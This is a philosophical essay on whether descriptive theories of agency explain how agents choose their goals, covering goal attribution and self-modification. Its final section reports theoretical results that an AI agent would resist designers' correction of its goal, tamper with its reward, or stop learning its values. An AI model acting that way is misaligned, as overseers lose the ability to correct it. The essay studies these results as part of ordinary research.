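# Can descriptive accounts of agency explain how an agent chooses its goals?

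## Accomplishing a goal and choosing one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. People are agents and, on most views, so are many animals. Computer scientists also use the word for robots and programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. A theory of agency, whether from philosophy, psychology, biology or computer science, is descriptive if it describes what agents are and how they behave without prescribing what they should do. Most descriptive accounts start with an agent that already has a goal and explain how the agent pursues it. They explain much less about how the agent chose that goal over another.

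A goal, which philosophers also call an end, is a state of affairs or an activity that an agent's organised behaviour tends to bring about. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal, and a final goal for its own sake. If someone saves money to buy a boat, and wants the boat in order to sail, then saving the money and getting the boat are instrumental goals. Sailing is a final goal if she does it simply because she loves it.

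The theory of action that most philosophers treat as standard uses an agent's goals to explain actions without explaining the goals themselves. Donald Davidson laid its groundwork in the 1960s. Roughly, something a person does is an intentional action if the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. On his early view, those states match the premises of a short piece of reasoning. The major premise corresponds to the agent's goal, and the minor premise to the agent's idea of how to attain it. For example, I want the room lit, and flipping the switch will light it, so I flip the switch. This reasoning explains why I flip the switch, but not why I want the room lit.

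Economists and decision theorists also describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. The numbers represent an agent's preferences among those outcomes and among gambles over them. Suppose a traveller prefers the coast to the mountains, and the mountains to staying at home. We can assign 1 to the coast and 0 to home. If the traveller is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the coast and a 30 per cent chance of home, the mountains get 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. That sum is the gamble's expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the option whose expected utility is highest. We can use these numbers to work out what such an agent will choose in many situations. But the calculation takes the agent's preferences as given, and it would work equally well for someone who ranked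 home first.

### Freedom over means and freedom over ends

The usual terms for this difference are executive and motivational autonomy, two of the kinds of autonomy that the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguishes in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), a paper on the design of artificial agents. He treats autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from something, such as its physical surroundings or another agent, and it can be autonomous in one respect while dependent in another. Executive autonomy is freedom in how to reach a goal that someone or something has already set. Motivational autonomy means having, selecting or generating goals of one's own. Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy the complete form in his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011). In a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures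 and Autonomy* (2012, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin), he writes that an agent without it executes orders, with some latitude in when and how to act.

A thermostat has almost no autonomy of either kind. The course notes *Autonomous Systems* describe a "smart" one as having a goal (keep the room at 27 degrees), a temperature reading, two actions, and a rule that warms the room below 27 and cools it above. An engineer could improve it so that it learns how fast the building loses heat, uses the weather forecast, and holds the temperature to within a tenth of a degree on half the fuel. But a person would still set the target, and better control would not bring the thermostat any closer to choosing its own.

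The same holds for a highly skilled system. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of capacities that each come in degrees. The basic list has seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the others without outside control. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. It developed its own way of evaluating positions and made moves that nobody had taught it. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. AlphaZero therefore had about as much freedom in how it pursued a win as a chess player can have. But its developers supplied the rules and the scoring of wins and losses, and the scoring fixed what counted as getting better, so more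 training could only make it better at winning.

A club player who would lose every game against AlphaZero can still decide that she would rather play daring sacrifices than win, let her nephew beat her, or give up chess for gardening. AlphaZero lacks this power altogether. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, defines an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, and points out that an agent does not lose its autonomy by needing help with a particular goal. Someone who cannot leave her bed, for example, may rely on others for every errand and still decide which errands matter.

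Engineers often grade a system's autonomy only by how independently it accomplishes its goals. *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems* (Omicini, 2018) reproduces a scale from a United States military roadmap for unmanned vehicles. At the highest level, "fully autonomous", a system receives goals from humans and translates them into tasks without further human interaction. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) calls the engineers' notion "oddly weak", since philosophers use the word for the capacity to decide by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. Nothing in the idea of agency requires accomplishing goals and choosing them to remain separate. As Chai and Railton observe, the people who operate AI systems still specify most of those systems' goals, while natural agents, including humans, form and modify their end goals as well as their plans.

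An agent can have motivational autonomy without choosing its goals. A hungry animal has a goal of its own, in the sense that nobody ordered it to eat, but it didn't choose to be hungry. Castelfranchi's slides list several sources of goals. Evolution or a designer may build them in, or an agent may learn them, adopt them from others through orders, norms, help or exchange, or discover them by reasoning. On his account, the goals discovered by reasoning are instrumental, because planning and problem-solving create new means. He lists new final goals under learning, where a means can become an end and pleasure and pain play a part. If that list is right, an agent can have final goals that are fully its own without having reached any of them by reasoning.

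### Three questions in one

Ana has just graduated, and she could train as a surgeon or a cellist. She has the talent and an offer for both. Either training will take years and leave no time for the other.

A psychologist who has followed Ana since childhood may be able to predict what she will do. He knows about the uncle who died on the operating table, the early praise for her playing, and her dislike of uncertainty about money. His prediction relies on an answer to the *causal question* of what led an agent to have a particular goal. An observer who knows none of this history may notice that Ana practises for four hours every evening and has let a hospital placement lapse, and infer that she is currently pursuing a career in music. This inference answers the *attribution question* of which goal an agent has. Ana may agree with both of them and still be unsure about the *normative question*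 of which of the two goals she should adopt.

The question "How does an agent choose its goals?" can mean any of these, and the verb "explain" hides the difference. An explanation of Ana's choice might give its causes, or it might give the considerations that made the choice a good one. Knowing the causes doesn't settle whether the choice was good. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of work by Conte and Castelfranchi, describes how one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that suits the first agent's needs, even though it is not in the second agent's interest. If a cello teacher who badly wanted a famous pupil did this to Ana, we could explain fully and correctly what caused her choice, and the goal may still be a poor one for her. Or she may have taken up the cello to annoy her brother and have excellent reasons to go on with it.

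The answers can also be wrong in different ways. If Ana goes to medical school, a prediction that she would choose the conservatory was wrong. If she stops practising and shows no regret, the observer probably misread her. But her going to medical school does not show that she ought to have gone. People commonly think that someone can choose the wrong career, and Ana assumes this when she asks the normative question.

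Facts of one kind do bear on the others. Learning about the teacher's ambition might well make Ana trust her love of the cello less. But this relies on the further thought that a goal somebody planted in her for his own benefit deserves less weight, which is already a claim about what should count.

Ana's question is hard because operating and playing both attract her for their own sake. If she had one settled final goal, such as relieving as much suffering as she can, she could compare the two careers as means to it. Which one served it better would be a question of fact, even if the answer were hard to establish. Castelfranchi states as a basic principle that the value of means derives from the value of their ends. A final goal can't get its value this way, because it isn't a means to anything further. He adds that some goals get their weight from bodily needs and emotions, and that this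 felt value is not open to argument. That may correctly explain why the cello attracts Ana so strongly, but she wants to know whether to act on that attraction.

### Ideal agents and agents as found

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, seems relevant to how agents choose goals. The field developed largely among researchers concerned with AI safety. In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023), MacDermott divides it into a normative branch, which studies the ideal agent and how to build one in principle, and a descriptive branch, which studies agents as they occur in the world.

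The normative branch starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner and planner. No computer could run AIXI, and the model places it outside the environment it acts on. Real agents are part of the world and smaller than it, so they face four problems that AIXI doesn't. They have to work out whether to care about the consequences that a choice causes, those it is evidence for, or those that follow from it logically. They have to model a world too big for them to represent in full. They have to make sure that any successors they build, or any altered versions of themselves, remain aligned with them. And they have to keep their own parts from pursuing separate goals.

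On MacDermott's description, an ambitious agent would run into all of these problems while "trying to achieve its goals in the real world", so it already has goals when the problems arise. The normative branch sets standards for how an agent should believe, decide and delegate to serve the goal it has, and an agent with a dreadful goal could meet all of them. John Wentworth, who prefers the descriptive side of the field, had earlier drawn much the same line in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, where he expected well-designed agents to be able to modify themselves "while maintaining their goals". Even in the problem of successors, where someone does have to settle which goal a new agent should get, the answer comes from the agent that builds it. Ana cannot use that answer, because she lacks a goal and has no builder to supply one.

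The descriptive branch deals more directly with goals. MacDermott says its most ambitious aim is to take a description of a system that makes no mention of agency, such as the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and identify what goals, if any, the system has. This is a general form of the attribution question. A more modest aim, which he associates with a research programme called shard theory, is to understand agents well enough to guide how their goals form during training, which requires answers to the causal question. His list of problems for descriptive work also includes how an agent passes goals to its future self and how a group's goals relate to those of its members. Solving all of these problems would let us identify Ana's goals, trace their sources and perhaps change them, but whoever changed them would still have to decide what the new goals should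 be.

### What a complete description might leave out

Suppose Ana receives a complete descriptive account of herself, including her upbringing, the state of her brain, her present goals and their strength, and the process by which she will make up her mind. Any descriptive theory of goal choice has to answer the objection that she could read and believe all of it and still not know which life to pursue. This objection is related to the gap between "is" and "ought" that philosophers trace to David Hume.

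The objection needs the claim that the facts in a descriptive account, taken together, do not settle which goal Ana should adopt, even for a reader who draws every conclusion they support. The weaker claim, that the account contains no claim about what anyone should do, is true by definition and proves little on its own. An account can settle a question without stating the answer, just as a map can settle the distance between two towns without printing it.

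An opposing view is that a descriptive account may leave nothing out. Ana's deliberation is itself something that happens in the world. She imagines forty years of operations and forty years of rehearsals, notices which fills her with dread, argues with her sister, and eventually one option wins out. A good theory of goal formation would explain each of these steps, including her sense that the question is open. That sense might just be how an unfinished process feels from the inside, and it would fade once the process ended. Asking for a further fact about which goal was right would then be like asking what makes an organism alive after biologists have explained its digestion, growth and reproduction.

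The disagreement depends largely on whether Ana can make a mistake in choosing her goal. If she can think it through, choose surgery wholeheartedly and still choose wrongly, then there is some standard that the description of how she chose did not supply. Someone who thinks that description leaves nothing out can deny that she could be wrong in this way, but it is then hard to say what she would be regretting if, at fifty, she wished she had chosen the cello. They could instead look for the standard among the descriptive facts about her, such as what she would want if she knew more, or what simply being an agent commits her to. They would then have to explain why those facts, rather than others, should determine whether she chose rightly.

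## Reading a goal off a system

To explain how Ana came to have her goal, or to judge whether it is a good one, we first have to know what it is. The observer who saw her practise for four hours every evening inferred that she was pursuing a career in music. But he had seen only her behaviour, which other goals could also explain. She might want to be a surgeon and be practising to avoid thinking about how hard the training will be. Theories of goal attribution are attempts to specify what would make one of these explanations right.

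### The intentional stance

The best-known theory comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its material, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

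For example, we can predict without reading a chess computer's program that it won't take your knight if it "knows" that this would lead to the loss of its rook and "wants" to avoid that. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires just when we can predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. He considers this an objective matter, because the strategy either works on a given system or it doesn't, but an observer can only discover the pattern by trying the strategy. The theory implies that a system has whichever goal best predicts its behaviour.

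Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to a system the desires it *ought* to have. For people, he starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and he notes that naming one of these usually ends a series of "why?" questions. This "ought" is a default for making predictions. If a man walks into a burning house, an observer who expected him to want safety will look for another goal, such as rescuing a child.

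An observer can easily adopt the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett applies it to thermostats and apple trees, and he quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. The observer therefore needs a way to tell when talk of goals explains more than a mechanical description would.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They contrast two ways to describe a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A *device* description directly states which output follows each input, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* description names a goal and derives the outputs that would best achieve it.

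Some systems are much easier to describe in one of these ways than the other. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is easier to describe by its goal. "It wants to win at Go" is short, whereas even the part of the program that picks a move without searching ahead is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

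The calculation has three steps:

1. For each device rule on a list, work out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system followed that rule. Take a weighted average over the rules and call it D.
2. For each goal on a list, work out how probable the same behaviour would be if the system pursued that goal, usually choosing one of the best actions and sometimes making a mistake. Average over the goals and over different rates of error, and call the result A.
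3. Treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely before seeing any behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The two halves cancel:

P(agent | behaviour) = ½A / (½A + ½D) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The list of goals had one entry for each balloon. The device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, but this still allowed more than 10¹⁴ rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 940 times as large as D, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability was a few in a billion. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the difficulty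 of reaching the balloon made up for the detours.

In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned round before reaching it, and went to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal would be unlikely to take this path, so a device rule explained it better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent's goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent description explained the path much better than the device rule did. They could also track how probable each balloon was as the current goal at each step. This is the closest the method comes to describing the choice of a goal, and it treats the choice as a random event whose probability depends only on how many steps have passed. An observer could use it to learn roughly when Ana switched from surgery to music, but not why she switched.

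The answer also depends on which rules and goals are on the lists. If the triangle had been heading for an empty corner, the calculation could not have identified that goal, because nobody had included it. Orseau and his co-authors accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. They also describe a version that covers every rule and goal a computer could express and gives shorter ones more weight. But a device rule can then contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer by no more than a fixed amount. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest counting computing time as well as length.

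### Changing what actions do

A method based only on what a system actually does can also mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, so the method may classify it as an agent with that goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues add that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

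Under their own definition, a system is an agent, roughly, if it would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues work through the case of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time, and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and on the left with a probability of 10 per cent. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

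0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will go right. But so will a mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square whatever is there, and so will one that has a mere habit of setting off to the right.

Experiments can separate these three mice. Suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left, instead of the right, 90 per cent of the time. The mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left, while the other two will keep going right. Now suppose the experimenter leaves the cheese mostly on the right but changes the ice, so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that wants the right-hand square will both set off to the left, and only the mouse with the habit will still set off to the right. In both experiments the change has to last long enough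 for the mouse to learn about it. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would not separate the mice, because even the one that wants cheese would have no way to know it had moved.

Kenton and his co-authors generalise this procedure into algorithms that use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Experiments improve on passive observation because they can distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour under ordinary conditions.

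The definition excludes an ordinary thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. The same applies to most programs that developers train by trial and error and then freeze. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That seems right, but it leaves less clear whose goal the observer has found. If the thermostat qualifies only when we include its designers, the goal of a warm room seems to be theirs.

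### One behaviour, many goals

The methods described so far assume that a system with a goal pursues it fairly competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They imagine an observer who already knows how a person would act in every situation and tries to split this behaviour into a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent what the person values. The planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes.

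For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So even complete knowledge of how someone acts doesn't, by itself, rule out any hypothesis about what she values.

Take a robot that turns left at every junction. At least three kinds of explanation fit it:

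| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Turns left |
| Anti-rational: chooses the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Turns left |
| Fixed: turns left whatever the reward | Any number | Any number | Turns left |

Watching the robot at more junctions won't help, because all three explanations predict a left turn every time. If the planner is fixed, the robot could value turning right above everything else and still never do it.

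Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, favours the three empty explanations in the table over a realistic account of a person's values and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations adds little more than a short instruction to the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's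 values from its exact opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols.

Some of these results are more secure than others. How simple an account is depends on the programming language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the correct account of a person has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. They argue informally that a realistic account is more complex than the empty ones, and they label this claim a conjecture. The problem of the opposite account doesn't depend on that conjecture. Picking the wrong account can also do harm, because whatever someone does to serve the person's values, there is a reward function on which the result falls short by at least half of the largest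 possible shortfall.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. Observers can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone. People generally agree about what others want, which suggests that they already share many such assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose because their reward function represents what a person in fact values, so the gap they prove is between two kinds of fact about her. For example, whether Ana loves the cello is a fact about her, even if nobody could tell from her behaviour.

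An agent's beliefs also make its goal harder to infer. Ana let a hospital placement lapse, perhaps because she doesn't want to be a surgeon, or because she wrongly believed that the hospital would hold it for her. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows how to recover an agent's beliefs when its goal is known. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter gradually makes the condition more common and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must regard the two as equally good, which reveals how effective it takes each of them to be. By repeating this test, an observer can reconstruct a competent agent's picture of how its environment works, but only if the observer already knows that the agent wants to cure the patient. Levine notes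 that recovering both the goal and the picture of the world from behaviour alone is impossible without further assumptions.

### Meaningful and trivial goals

If behaviour fits so many goals, there may be no fact about which systems have goals at all. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is such a fact only relative to a frame of reference. They start from a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. An observer must make a choice before applying any of these conditions. When a person feels her way with a stick, for example, the observer must decide whether the stick is part of her or her surroundings. The causal test for agents also depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

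The condition about goals matters most here. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe every system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. And if we assume that a system values every outcome at zero, then whatever it does is as good as any alternative, so its behaviour is always perfectly rational. We need a principle beyond the behaviour itself to say that these goals are trivial and that an animal's search for food is not.

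Dennett's theory suggests one such principle: a goal is meaningful if attributing it improves our predictions. Saying that the broken thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees fails this test, because we can predict its behavior just as well by knowing that it always outputs 20. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests another, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A purely physiological description is unlikely to show what these activities have in common with each other but not with the rest of the animal's behavior. If the goal of getting food does show this, and lets us make predictions we couldn't otherwise make, we have good reason to attribute it. The broken thermostat does only one thing, so a goal would have nothing to unify. Some theorists would instead count a system's goals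 as meaningful when they help keep the system in existence.

Abel and his co-authors call the choice of principle arbitrary, but they show only that behaviour alone doesn't select the principle. It doesn't follow that all principles are equally good. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open which ways of choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention predictive power as a candidate. Someone who believes that the rock wants to convince us it is a rock will predict its path down a hill no better than someone who knows only its shape and the slope, and probably worse.

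### Narrowing the candidates

To test whether the left-turning robot has a goal, a mechanic could swap its steering wires, so that the command for "left" turns it right, and give it time to adjust. If the robot changes its commands and still ends up on the left, something inside it is tracking where it goes, and she can rule out a planner that simply outputs "left". If it keeps sending the same command and now goes right at every junction, she has little reason to think that its goal is to be on the left. She could also open the casing. A jammed steering rod would explain the left turns without any goal. A map, a table of scores for different places, and a routine that compares routes by their scores would be much better evidence of a goal.

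Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to what the mechanic finds. The robot's responses to the swapped wires are part of its behaviour, and an anti-rational planner that disvalues being on the left would adapt to the wires just as well as a rational planner that values it. Even finding that the routine picks the route with the lowest score wouldn't show that the robot is anti-rational, because engineers often write scores as costs and have a program choose the lowest, and nobody concludes from this that the program disvalues its destination. The two explanations may describe the same thing in a machine this simple, but they don't in a person. Someone who spends every evening on what she loves is in a very different state from someone who keeps doing what she hates, and further evidence can tell them apart, such as what she says about it and whether she is relieved when a concert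 is cancelled.

Looking inside a system also requires interpretation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes to identify agents from the machine alone, regardless of how it was made. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) The method looks for a consistent way to read the machine's internal states as beliefs about such a world. But even a machine with no outputs, which can't influence anything, can have a consistent reading on which its internal states influence the world. So an observer who finds a table of numbers inside the robot still needs a reason to call it a table of values, and the best reason is usually how the rest of the robot uses it.

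The evidence is never enough to establish a single answer, but together these methods can narrow the reasonable answers to very few. They require us to assume that the system is roughly competent and that its parts mean what their use suggests. We make such assumptions about other people all the time. When the resulting predictions hold up in new circumstances, as they often do, we have some reason to trust the assumptions.

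Suppose the observer applies all of this to Ana. He finds that she would practise even if nobody could hear her, that she turns down a second hospital placement after learning that it won't be held for her, and that his predictions about her stay accurate for months. He concludes, with good reason, that she is pursuing a career in music for its own sake. Ana might be surprised, since people don't always know what they have been working towards. She might also reply that in that case she should stop and go to medical school, which would be consistent with everything he has found.

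The observer might instead find that her behaviour is mixed, and put the probability that she is pursuing music at 60 per cent. This number measures his confidence that music is her goal. If she practised for ten more evenings, it might rise to 70, but she would have no more reason to become a cellist.

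## Why a utility maximiser keeps the goal it has

We can know an agent's goal without knowing whether the agent would change it if it could. Theorists have answered this question for the utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If it could rewrite its own goal, it would normally choose not to. Their reasoning explains why such an agent keeps its goal, but not how it came to have that goal.

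### What the numbers represent

The traveller who preferred the coast to the mountains, and the mountains to home, had utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when we can assign numbers like these. It has four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
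- Transitivity: if it prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to home, it prefers the coast to home.
- Continuity: with those same preferences, there is some gamble between the coast and home that it finds exactly as good as the mountains.
- Independence: if it prefers the coast to the mountains, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of the coast to a 50 per cent chance of the mountains, provided that the other 50 per cent brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

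If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, some utility function represents them, so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, multiplying the traveller's utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 120 for the coast, 90 for the mountains and 20 for home. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the coast and a 30 per cent chance of home is then worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, still the same as the mountains, and the traveller would make all the same choices.

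The axioms concern how preferences fit together, whatever they are preferences for. Someone who ranks home first and the coast last can satisfy them just as well as the traveller does. We would then have two utility functions, and nothing in the theorem ranks one above the other. We can't even compare individual numbers across the two, because each has its own arbitrary scale. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, note that most economic theory assumes that something outside the model fixes the utility function and that it can't change. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

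A maximiser normally uses its utilities only to compare ordinary actions. In an example from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, giving a patient penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin. To find out whether the agent would change its utilities, we have to add replacing its utility function to the actions it compares.

### Changing the goal as one more action

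In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all intelligent systems would have a drive to preserve their goals. Miller and his co-authors give a simple version of the argument. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. Since it hasn't changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Wanting paperclips will almost certainly lead to more of them.

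This argument assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what happens with and without that assumption. In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function it will have at the next step. Every utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is

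u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The *realistic* agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts that it will act on any new goal it gets. The *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. The *ignorant* agent also scores the future by its present goal, but it predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change how it acts.

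Imagine an agent with goal A. It can keep A, switch to goal B, or switch to goal C, which any outcome satisfies completely. Suppose each unit of A or B is worth one point to an agent with that goal, and the maximum score for any goal is 10,000.

| Action | Units of A produced | Units of B produced | Realistic score | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
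| Switch to B | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Switch to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |

The realistic agent keeps A. The hedonistic agent would switch to B if A and B were the only options, but it does best by switching to C, after which it need not produce anything. The ignorant agent expects to go on producing 100 units of A whatever it does, so it is indifferent and might switch by accident.

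The ignorant agent has made a mistake about the future, but the realistic and hedonistic agents can accept the same forecast of how many units each action will produce and still choose differently. They evaluate the forecast by different rules, so a better forecast wouldn't make them choose the same action.

The hedonistic agent's rule also needs a way to compare scores from different utility functions, which the representation theorem doesn't provide. Its preference for B over A assumes that a point of B is worth as much as a point of A. But we could divide every score B gives by 100 without changing any preference B represents. Switching to B would then score 10, and the agent would keep A if those were its only options. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by giving every utility function the same range, from 0 to 1. That is a reasonable choice for a model, but it doesn't follow from the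 agent's preferences.

They illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets a reward for winning, and its utility is the reward it receives. The interface has a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will use the command, because no course of action can earn a higher total than a perfect score at every step. A realistic agent will see that its future self, satisfied by any move whatever, would be worse at winning chess, and it will leave the bug alone. (In the formal definition, the hedonistic agent also overlooks how a new goal will change its actions, but Everitt and colleagues point out that correcting this doesn't alter the result.)

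Their proof about the realistic agent starts by supposing that the agent now makes the best possible choices by its first goal. If it handed control to a future self that would choose worse by that goal in some situation that might arise, its expected score would fall. It can avoid this loss by keeping its present way of choosing, so it won't hand over control to such a self. Its next self will therefore also make the best possible choices by the first goal, and the same reasoning applies to the self after that. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

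Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that this agent does well by its original goal, because that is what its evaluation rule measures. The theorem also rules out the agent losing its goal by breaking a tie carelessly. But the theorem has limits, because an agent that won't rewrite its goal of getting rewards might still tamper with the chess program to get the reward without winning. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal. Even if they built it to learn its values gradually, it may want to modify itself to stop learning. These are all good decisions by the agent's first goal, and designers who object to them are using a different standard.

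Suppose Ana wanted only to be a surgeon, and someone offered her a pill that would make her love the cello instead. She would refuse it if she judged it as the realistic agent would, however happy it would make her. If she judged as the hedonistic agent would, she would want whichever pill made her easiest to please, and might end up delighted with a trivial life. Neither rule seems obviously right for a person, and other rules are possible, such as giving some weight to past and future values as well as present ones. A theory that builds in one of these rules can predict whether she will take the pill, but it assumes an answer to how she should judge it.

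Miller and his co-authors might say that the hedonistic agent never really changes its goal. They discuss an AI with an internal meter that measures its progress towards some goal X. If the AI rewires the meter to show a higher number, they conclude that its goal was always a high number on the meter, not X. Similarly, we could say that the hedonistic agent always wants to score highly by whatever goal it has at the time. On that description, it too keeps its deepest goal, which it didn't choose either.

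### Slips and bargains

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption and let each choice fall short of the best by up to some small amount ε. By step t, they found, the value the agent stands to lose from then on can be as large as

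ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, and 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have achieved. Because of discounting, losing everything from step 67 onwards reduces the value calculated at the first step by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might therefore accept a modification that eventually leads to this total loss.

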